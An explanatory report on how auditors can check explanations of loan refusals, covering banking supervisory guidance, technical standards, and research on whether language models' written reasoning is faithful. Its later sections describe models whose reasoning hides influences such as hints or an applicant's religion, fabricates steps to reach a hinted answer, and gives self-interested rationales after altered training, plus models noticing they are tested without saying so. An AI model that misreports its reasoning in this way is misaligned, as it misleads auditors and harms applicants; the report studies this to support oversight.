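- It falls only slightly short of the explainability standard, and the supervisor has considered how risky its use is.
- The bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, better control of data and human oversight.
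- Where failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank is ready to stop using the model quickly. Automatic circuit breakers could halt it in extreme conditions.

For capital calculations, the paper suggests limiting such models to certain kinds of risk or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement below what a standard method would give. This caps the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if the model can't be explained.

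The case for waivers is that a ban has drawbacks too, since banks might have to give up models that predict losses better and customers might get worse service. This argument is strongest where no individual is owed a reason, for instance when a bank forecasts how much cash its branches need.

### Objections to the waiver

The second condition assumes that a model's shortfall can be measured, but the paper lists the lack of accepted measures of correct or complete explanations among the weaknesses of current methods. cdbf.ch also advises treating the idea of a limited gap with caution. Without a measure, a bank could run SHAP on its neural network and call the remaining gap small, and the supervisor would have no clear ground for disagreeing.

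Superior performance can also be difficult to establish. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Canadian report which holds that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. In lending, a bank also doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the new network would approve 500 people whom the formula refused, and refuse 500 whom the formula approved. The bank knows who repaid in the second group, but it never lent to the first. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the first group, though some of them would default.

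The safeguards also test for particular faults. Repeatability tests, for example, check whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same case. A network that always deducts 6 points from foreign nationals with low incomes and high debts would pass these tests, and staff who see only the scores would have no reason to suspect the deduction.

A supervisor's waiver also wouldn't release the bank from its duties to applicants under data protection or consumer credit law. The paper notes that existing guidance on model risk doesn't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers, and recommends adding simple explanations and channels for complaints. It also calls for higher standards where outsiders are likely to need an explanation. By that test, a model that refuses loans should rarely qualify for a waiver.

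### The United States after April 2026

The April 2026 guidance replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which was the basis for much of the American part of that comparison. The new guidance sets weaker expectations for explanations. A bank can assess conceptual soundness by evaluating the model's theoretical construction, but for some models "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore validate its neural network by comparing it with the old formula, without examining an explanation.

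The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several older documents on the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). One was a handbook that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited as an example because it called for deciding whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Another was the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

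The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, so an examiner can't record a departure as a failure. Supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. If a bank has adopted the guidance's principles as internal policy, its internal auditors can record a departure as a failure to follow that policy.

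The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may have more contact with state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called them too novel and said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. If the bank used a language model to read application files and recommend refusals, the guidance would leave the bank to choose suitable controls.

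The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. The framework, prepared with the help of AI (OCC, 2026), covers credit decisions among other uses. One of its sixteen components is documentation and auditability, and another is internal audit and independent challenge. It suggests that controls could be stricter where failure would have more serious consequences.

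Under the OCC's framework, a bank may consider about ten factors when it rates the risk of a use of AI, including explainability, the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A model that is hard to explain might get a higher risk rating and more checks. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so an examiner couldn't fail a bank under it for giving a poor explanation.

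Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks leaves borrowers unprotected. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's Evan LeFlore asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model refused someone. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. American law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so the audits would add more than the guarantee, because they could test whether those reasons are true.

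### Canada's guideline

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published its final rules on model risk and AI on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The rules take effect on 1 May 2027. During the consultation, firms asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it for each stage of a model's life.

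Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the people responsible for an AI model should consider from the start how explainable it needs to be, and whether a black-box model needs other controls. Development standards should include explainability requirements, which can vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers should evaluate how explainable the model is for its intended use. The bank should pass explanatory outputs to the people who need them when it puts the model into service.

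An assessor could fault a bank that used a neural network for loans and had no explainability requirement for it, or whose reviewers had never considered the matter. But each bank sets its own requirement. If it had decided that a list of the three most important inputs was enough, the reviewer could confirm that the network produced such lists without asking which reference group the lists used.

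The guideline also permits something close to the waiver. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls, or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require the bank to show that the model clearly outperforms simpler ones, but the guideline does not. An auditor should therefore check the justification in the approval file for evidence of better performance.

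For every model with more than negligible risk, the bank must record its version, the date it entered service, its reviewer and approver, its data sources, its approved uses and its limitations. The bank should also keep retired models for a set period. These records would help an auditor in November find the model used to refuse an applicant in March. They don't have to include the inputs to individual decisions, so the bank could keep them all and still be unable to reproduce the score of 59.

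### Britain, Switzerland and insurance supervisors

The British position rests on principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority published in May 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, these treat a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity, which affects how closely a bank must control the model. Banks should also understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. An auditor could therefore fault a bank whose loan officers had never been told about a model's weaknesses, but the principles do not specify what form the explanation of a single score must take or how accurate it must be.

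FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, made explainability a key point of its December 2024 guidance on AI. It warned that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. FINMA looked more closely at an application's explainability when the firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. To judge whether the results were plausible and robust, it examined what drove them and how the application behaved under different conditions. This comes closer to testing an explanation than most supervisory guidance does, because it could reveal that a bank had reported the wrong drivers. FINMA still has to decide case by case what counts as plausible.

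In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on applying its existing principles to AI. The paper says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially outcomes that affect customers or solvency. Insurers could use only simple systems, use complex ones only to challenge traditional models, or deploy complex ones with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME. If these tools don't explain a system well enough, insurers should document other controls, such as human oversight. Auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders.

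The insurance paper's sample explanation for a customer attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. An auditor couldn't check these figures without knowing the comparison behind them. In the loan case, account age has 51% of the influence and income has 20% if the bank compares the applicant with all applicants, but the shares are 15% and 60% if it compares them with approved newcomers. The insurer's explanation has to be "meaningful", and a customer could find an explanation based on either comparison meaningful.

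### Technical standards

Some technical standards set requirements, while others offer advice that an auditor can use as criteria but that an organisation can ignore without violating the standard.

| Document | What it covers | Could an assessor find a failure? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | The explanation itself | Only after adding a test and a pass mark | Voluntary guidance, published in 2021 |
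| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A choice of explanation methods for different purposes | No, it gives guidance | Technical specification, published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Yes, in its procedures | Published in 2023, open to certification |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for different groups | Yes, once someone has chosen a level | Voluntary standard, approved in 2021 |
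| European drafts for the AI Act | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Not reliably while the wording can change | Drafts |

The American standards agency NIST comes closest to describing a good explanation in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). NIST says a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs. The explanation should be understandable to its intended readers and correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

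NIST keeps the first principle separate from the third, so a system can meet the first while giving false reasons. If the network had ignored account age, telling the refused applicant "Your account is too new" would still meet the first two principles, but it would fail the third. NIST sets no threshold for accuracy, so an auditor applying the third principle would have to choose a faithfulness test and decide in advance what result would count as failing.

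ISO/IEC TS 6254 helps with the earlier decision of which explanation method to use. It describes approaches to explainability and relates them to different stakeholders' goals over a system's life. An auditor could use it to question why the bank gave its validators only counterfactuals, but the bank wouldn't breach any rule by ignoring it.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, including policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrective action. Independent certifiers can assess an organisation against these requirements. An annex lists controls for areas such as technical documentation, event logs and information for users, and an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A certifier could report a failure if the bank had decided to log every score and hadn't done so. To report a failure over incorrect SHAP values,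 the certifier would need to find a procedure that should have prevented the error. Certification therefore provides little evidence about the explanation in any one refusal letter.

IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, the public, accident investigators and expert witnesses. For users, the lowest levels concern documentation and training, and level 3 requires a function that explains on request what the system has just done. An assessor can check whether that function exists, which makes this the clearest pass-or-fail requirement among the published standards. But the standard leaves others to decide which level a bank's credit model needs. Although it defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, it prescribes no measurement that would detect a plausible but false explanation.

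For the AI Act, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and a more specific standard on logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970. The standards are meant to set out the Act's short articles in technical detail. A provider that follows one of them will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only after the standard is finished and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The standards will be voluntary, so an assessor who finds that a provider has departed from one must still check whether the provider met the law in another way.

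Logging will probably be the easiest of the three subjects to audit, because an auditor can check whether a log contains the applicant's utilisation and the version of the model. It is much harder to establish from a file whether an employee understood an explanation well enough to overrule the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Canadian guideline leave much of the detail to the organisation, so for now an auditor can get the most out of these process rules by examining what the bank wrote under them. Almost any explanation will pass if the bank's policy requires only that explanations be "appropriate". But if the policy requires staff to name the reference group and an independent recalculation to agree to within one point, an internal auditor can test the letter sent to the refused applicant and report any failure.

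## Reasons written by language models as audit evidence

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large language model, a type of system that the American guidance on model risk excludes. The model reads each application file, recommends approval or refusal, and writes a short paragraph of reasons. For the refused applicant, it writes: "Utilisation of 70% and a two-year-old account outweigh the applicant's regular income." A loan officer might have written the same paragraph, and the bank could copy it into the refusal letter. The auditor still has to find out whether these reasons contributed to the refusal.

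### How a rationale arises

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a calculation over all the text so far and selects a likely continuation. If it writes its recommendation first, such as "refuse", it then writes reasons that are likely to follow that word and the file it was given. The model learned from text that includes many refusals with sensible reasons, so its rationale will usually sound sensible too. But this process doesn't ensure that the rationale describes the calculation that led to "refuse".

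Many language models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so the reasoning text can influence the answer. It may also have no influence if the input alone already makes one answer almost certain.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. The first is that a model computes many things in parallel, while text is sequential and can follow at most one of several routes to the answer. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found ordinary addition combined with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools,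 carrying the one. The second reason is that the routes can back each other up, so removing a written step may not change the answer. In one example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning about the square root of 144 left the answer at 12. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from smaller models.

They expect a faithful text to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how these led to the answer, but not to list every internal calculation. For the refused loan, the text would have to name utilisation and account age if they mattered, and nationality if that mattered too.

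### Rationales, reasoning text, logs and internals

An auditor may receive several kinds of record from a system like this, and they support different findings.

| Record | What it can establish about the refusal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale given with the answer | Which reasons the system stated, and whether they match the file and the bank's policy | Whether those reasons produced the refusal |
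| Reasoning text before the answer | Which facts and intermediate results the model had written down before it answered | Influences that never reached the text, and whether the answer depended on the text at all |
| Log of an agent's actions | Which records the agent opened, what they contained and what it sent | Whether the agent used what it opened |
| Evidence from the model's internals | Whether a concept was active inside the model, or whether altering it changes the output | A complete account of the causes |

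An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by requesting a credit report. If that software writes the log of what the agent did, the log doesn't depend on the model's own account. If a rationale cites a false credit utilisation of 70%, for example, the log could show that the figure came from the credit agency's report, while the rationale would only repeat it. A summary that the model writes of its own actions is another rationale.

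*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which a model used a calculator, received a wrong result and reported the correct answer anyway. A tool that reads the model's internals suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. In this case, the log at least shows that the calculator's result and the model's answer differ. If the calculator had been right, the log would have looked the same whether the model used the result or ignored it. A log showing that the bank's agent opened the applicant's foreign repayment history therefore doesn't prove that the history affected its decision. The auditor could test whether it did by running the agent again with a different history.

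In another of their cases, a model invented a file name when it called a tool. A log would record the request for the invented file but not the reason for it. The researchers found the reason by editing the instructions. When they removed a rule telling the model to respond with "NO other text", it pointed out that the file was missing.

### The experiments of 2023

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a planted influence on a model's answers would appear in its written reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the reasoning text never mentioned the pattern but instead contained arguments for the wrong answers.

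In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answers changed. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 reasoning texts per question. They then cut each text off after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on the algebra problems, from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science test, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning.

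Inserting a mistake into one step and having the model continue from there ranked the tests in broadly the same order. Two further checks examined whether the reasoning helped through something other than its stated content. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, so the model wasn't relying on information encoded in the exact wording.

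If a model would have given the same answer without its written reasoning, that reasoning may still be accurate, but the auditor has one less reason to believe it. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned how far that result extends, because it came from a single family of models.

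Some researchers still treat reasoning text as an explanation despite these findings. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, central claims about a method or its safety depended on the text being faithful.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Companies have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where the model used the hint, Claude's reasoning text mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The texts that left the hint out were longer on average, so brevity wasn't the cause.

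*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. An auditor therefore can't apply one model's rate to another, or perhaps even to the next version of the same model.

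Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A keyword count can't show this, since a final answer is usually much shorter and leaves out most things. Either way, a bank that stores only the final answer for an audit loses most of the acknowledgements. Some commercial providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning text, so the bank may never have the original.

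The percentages also depend on the method used to classify the texts. According to Young, three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for one type of hint, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A provider that reports "80% faithful" should say which method it used.

Some researchers think tests with hints make reasoning text look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) applied other measures to texts that had failed such a test, and for some models more than half passed. Allowing more computation for each question raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being explicitly mentioned. For example, if a professor's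 remark leads a model to look for arguments for answer A, and those arguments then lead it to choose A, the text is incomplete, but the reasons in it partly determined the answer.

The hints in these experiments were also easy to use, because a model can copy an answer it has just read without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied questions that models couldn't answer without a clue. When a model needed reasoning text to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that use. METR recommends thinking of the text more as a scratchpad for difficult tasks than as a story about the model's reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into reasoning and follows their effects, also links the text's causal role to the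 difficulty of the task.

This should reassure an auditor checking a long calculation, such as an applicant's cash flow over five years. It is little help in checking for discrimination, because a single word in the file can change a decision without the model needing to write out any steps.

### What goes unmentioned in loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model read a few applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, a program wrote two versions of an application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reversed it, and recorded both decisions.

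An attribute counted as an unmentioned influence if it met two conditions. First, the decisions had to shift in one direction more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of attributes tested. Second, the reasoning could cite the attribute as a consideration in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Dismissing an attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it.

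In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence on religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the model's reasoning treated it as an insurmountable problem in one case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It did not give religion as a reason in either case. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. An auditor who searched the reasoning for religion would have missed about seven in eight of those pairs.

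Five of the seven models favoured women, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Demographic details appeared far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning than in the other models', sometimes only with a note that they were irrelevant to the loan. Its reasoning gives an auditor more evidence to examine, though the influences on its decisions may be just as strong as in the other models.

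The researchers tested the method by planting influences that they told a model either to hide or to state openly. The method detected 85% of those the model was told to hide and correctly set aside all those it was told to state. It can still miss attributes that nobody proposed. Altered applications may also differ in unintended ways, although a filter removed 42% of the proposed attributes for that reason. Arcuschin and colleagues treat each result as a candidate for an audit, not as a finding of discrimination.

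A shift of 3.7 points also does not explain any single refusal. The experiment collected only one response to each version of an application, and a language model can give different answers to the same application. To investigate a particular applicant's refusal, the auditor should submit each version many times. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a model that misread a short piece of computer code. The model made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters. If the bank's model refused the applicant in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after a change of nationality, the auditor would have strong evidence that nationality caused the refusals, whatever reasons the model gave.

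### Rationales as predictions

A rationale can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produced it. If the bank's model really refused the loan because of high utilisation and a new account, it should respond differently to a similar applicant with low utilisation and an old account. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure. An observer sees a model's answer about one case and predicts its answer about a similar case, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

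gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an auditor predicts 70 of 100 decisions correctly without the rationales and 80 with them, errors fall from 30 to 20, a gain of 10/30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, with other models as the observers and 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from tables of data on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%, or roughly 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

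A model's own explanations also helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage in another way and didn't find it. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. The tests differ enough that both results could be right, but an auditor shouldn't yet give a rationale extra weight just because the model wrote it about itself.

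Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it steered the car into the four men, although nothing in its first explanation indicated that the swap would change its choice.

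An average gain across thousands of cases therefore doesn't show that the paragraph in one applicant's file is reliable. But the auditor can treat that paragraph as a set of predictions and check them. The rationale for the refused loan implies that an older account would have helped. If the model still refuses the same application with the account age changed to ten years and utilisation to 20%, the stated reasons were at best incomplete.

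### "Follow the Norm" and the rationale as an account

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit can use a model's rationale without settling whether it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. In Bovens's account of accountability, a forum judges an actor's explanation without being able to observe the actor's inner processes. Nguyen and colleagues propose treating the AI system as a "proxy actor", so that a forum can question its rationale as testimony, even if the system composed it after the decision. They stress that this is a method for auditing and doesn't make the system a responsible person.

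The experiment tested whether a model's rationales reveal the norms in its training data. The researchers took 2,894 records on fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday rules of conduct drawn from online communities, and used GPT-5 mini to write a contrary version of each rule. They then gave two copies of each of three mid-sized models a little extra training, one copy on the original rules and the other on the contrary ones. They compared these copies with the unmodified models, both without special instructions and with instructions that pushed towards or against honesty.

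The models responded to 100 dilemmas. In half, an AI assistant discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner. In the other half, an AI administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment. Each model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the matter and write a rationale. Two of the researchers sorted 180 rationales per model by the main type of reason, without knowing which version had produced each one.

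Without special instructions, 40% of the untouched LLaMA-3.2-11B model's rationales cited rules or professional limits and another 40% cited principles such as fairness. After training on the contrary rules, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. When the instructions were to be honest and fair, all rationales from every version cited moral principles. Under the opposite instruction, 85% of the untouched model's rationales cited self-interest. Each of the nine combinations of training and instructions had only about 20 rationales, so 85% means 17 of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

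Among the other models, Pixtral-12B reached about 65% self-interest, but many of its texts were incoherent. Qwen-3.5-9B changed less, and about 70% of its rationales still cited moral reasons after the contrary training.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that words common in the training data were common in the rationales, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. They see this as an audit trail from the rationale back to the data. However, one model had written all the contrary rules, and the scenarios built around them were 2.3 times as long as the others. The researchers acknowledge that the correlations may partly reflect that model's style rather than the norms.

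The argument works well for questions about stated norms. Suppose the bank's model writes that "recovering the debt from a foreign national would be difficult", and the bank's policy forbids staff to consider nationality. The auditor can report that the system gave a forbidden reason without proving that the reason changed the decision. By searching all the rationales for such reasons, the auditor could also find that the last round of training had changed which considerations the system presents as acceptable.

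Even then, the auditor needs to settle the norms in advance. The paper, for example, describes confidentiality as the safe course when it sets up its dilemmas, but treats concealment as misaligned in its results. An auditor who hadn't chosen a criterion beforehand could pass or fail the same rationale.

The argument fails for questions about cause. In the experiment, training on the contrary rules and a single instruction each produced self-interested rationales 85% of the time, so an auditor with only the texts couldn't have told which was responsible. The researchers knew because they had controlled both. They nevertheless suggest that rationales would let regulators reconstruct a system's logic and tell a technical error from a learned pattern of justification. For that, regulators would need the training records and the instructions in force, and probably the ability to rerun the model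 with one of them changed. Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions pose a harder version of this problem, because the forum can't question a system about a religious influence that its stated reasons omit.

Human testimony also carries weight because a witness can face consequences for lying. A language model faces no such consequences, and the bank remains accountable. The comparison with testimony is more convincing if the bank formally adopts the model's rationale as its own reason for the refusal. The auditor can then test that reason against the bank's other decisions, as they would any norm the bank cites.

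Auditors should not give a rationale extra credit for being well argued. In a separate test with 1,819 cases per version, 63% of responses from the LLaMA model trained on the contrary rules broke the reference norm but stated a rule that matched the chosen action, compared with 8% for the model without that training. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will find such consistent accounts harder to contest than confused ones.

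### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal calculation rather than rely on the text it writes, and has exposed cases where the written reasoning was false. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but a trace of its internal calculation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the steps fit.

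Developers already use such tools to assess their own models before release. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic did so for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. Anthropic used the tools to investigate questions it couldn't answer from the models' text, such as whether a model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't written this. No one knew the right answers, and Anthropic reported most of the results with reservations about how far to trust them.

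Researchers can check the tools in an "auditing game", where they train a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret objective, and see whether auditors find it more easily with a tool than without one. Several tools have helped in these games. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three of them also help with behaviour that nobody planted. All three translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into readable descriptions. An AI auditor read a transcript and predicted, with or without one of the tools, whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

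None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the main models, and this was true with AI auditors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For the tool that describes activations in free text, the descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

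Karvonen and colleagues think planted secrets are easier to find because they show up as something foreign to the prompt. With a loan file, the possible causes of the decision are all in the prompt. If the file mentions the applicant's religion, a tool will probably report that the concept of religion was active while the model read it. It would report this whether the model ignored religion or refused the loan because of it.

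The tools could still suggest what to investigate. In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and a tool pointed to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. An auditor with the training data could look for such pairs. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four such published cases, and in each a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

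Their experiment left out methods that alter a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. These methods give more direct evidence of causes, and Barez and colleagues recommend them for checking reasoning text. But they warn that an alteration can change more than intended and that the more precise methods are hard to apply to large models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that a match between a text and selected internal signals may cover only part of the calculation. The auditor also needs access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model from a provider usually can't give.

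For most questions about the refused loan, editing the file and running the model again is simpler than examining the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such edits, costs one to two dollars. Internal evidence matters more when no edit can isolate the cause, for example if the auditor suspects that the model recognises invented applications and treats them differently from real ones.

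## What an audit-ready explanation contains and how it is reviewed

An auditor can edit a loan file and run the model again only if the bank still has both. An auditor examining a March refusal in November depends on what the bank saved in March, whether the decision came from a language model or from the three-input formula.

### The contents of the record

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for logs that cover the data a system used, the model version, the output for each input, and the decisions people made. These entries would let an auditor recompute the score of 59 but not check the reasons in the refusal letter, because SHAP values also depend on the reference group and on how the program filled in unknown inputs. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) calls for records that support reviewing both single decisions and the whole process, and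 notes that their exact contents depend on the system and its purpose.

One way to settle the contents is to list what the auditor has to do with them:

- identify the exact version of the model that made the decision
- find out which figures the model received and where they came from
- run the decision and the explanation again and get the same results
- see which method, settings and reference group produced the explanation
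- read the results of any tests of the explanations
- compare the stated reasons with the bank's lending policy

For the refused loan, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 12 March with a score of 59; threshold 70 |
| Model | Scoring formula, version 3.2, in use since 5 January, with the file's fingerprint |
| Inputs and sources | Income of €28,000, from payslips; utilisation of 70%, from a credit agency's report of 10 March (€2,800 drawn, limit €4,000); account age of two years, from the bank's own records |
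| Explanation | SHAP values for the score: income −7, utilisation −10, account age −18 |
| Method and settings | Exact calculation over all eight sets of inputs; unknown inputs filled in independently; version of the software |
| Reference group | All applicants in the previous year, average score 94; chosen in January, with the reason for the choice |
| Tests | Independent recalculation of 200 explanations from version 3.2; all agreed to within one point, as the bank's policy requires |
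| Human involvement | A loan officer had the file open for four minutes, could have overruled the score, and left no note |
| Policy | Lending policy of 1 January, with the repayment study behind the weight on account age |
| Letter to the applicant | Main reason: the account is too new |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. The bank should make these entries by the day of the decision. If it chooses the reference group only after a complaint, it can pick whichever comparison suits it. The bank could also send an outside body a fingerprint of each day's records. That body could then detect later changes without having seen the records.

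### Reviewing the refused loan

The auditor starts with the model, because every later check depends on having the right one. Suppose the bank raised the weight on account age from 3 to 4 in June and kept only the new formula. In November, that formula gives the applicant 61 points. The auditor can't tell whether the bank miscalculated in March or correctly applied the old weight, and so can't make a finding on the score.

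The auditor checks the inputs next. The agency's report supports the 70% figure, since it shows a balance of €2,800 and a limit of €4,000. But the applicant's card statement shows that the limit was €7,000 by then, so the true utilisation was 40%, low enough for approval. If the bank had stored only "70%", the auditor could still tell from the statement that the figure was wrong, but not why. With the agency's report on file, the auditor can conclude that the bank copied the agency's data correctly and that the agency's limit was out of date.

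The auditor can rerun the decision with one line of arithmetic. With a neural network, the auditor would also need the code that prepares the inputs and the code that turns the network's output into a score. The record also has to include the threshold. Without it, the auditor can confirm the score but not that it should have led to a refusal.

To check the explanation, the auditor can first add up the SHAP values, which would catch an arithmetic error. They come to −35, the difference between 59 and the reference average of 94. To recalculate the individual values, the auditor needs the reference group. Without it, the auditor can't report an error even if the new values are quite different, because the two sets could both be correct, each for a different reference group. For a weighted sum, the group's averages are enough. For a neural network, the program has to combine the applicant's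 figures with those of real people in the group, so the bank must keep their records. If the method samples at random, the bank must also save the number of samples and the random seed.

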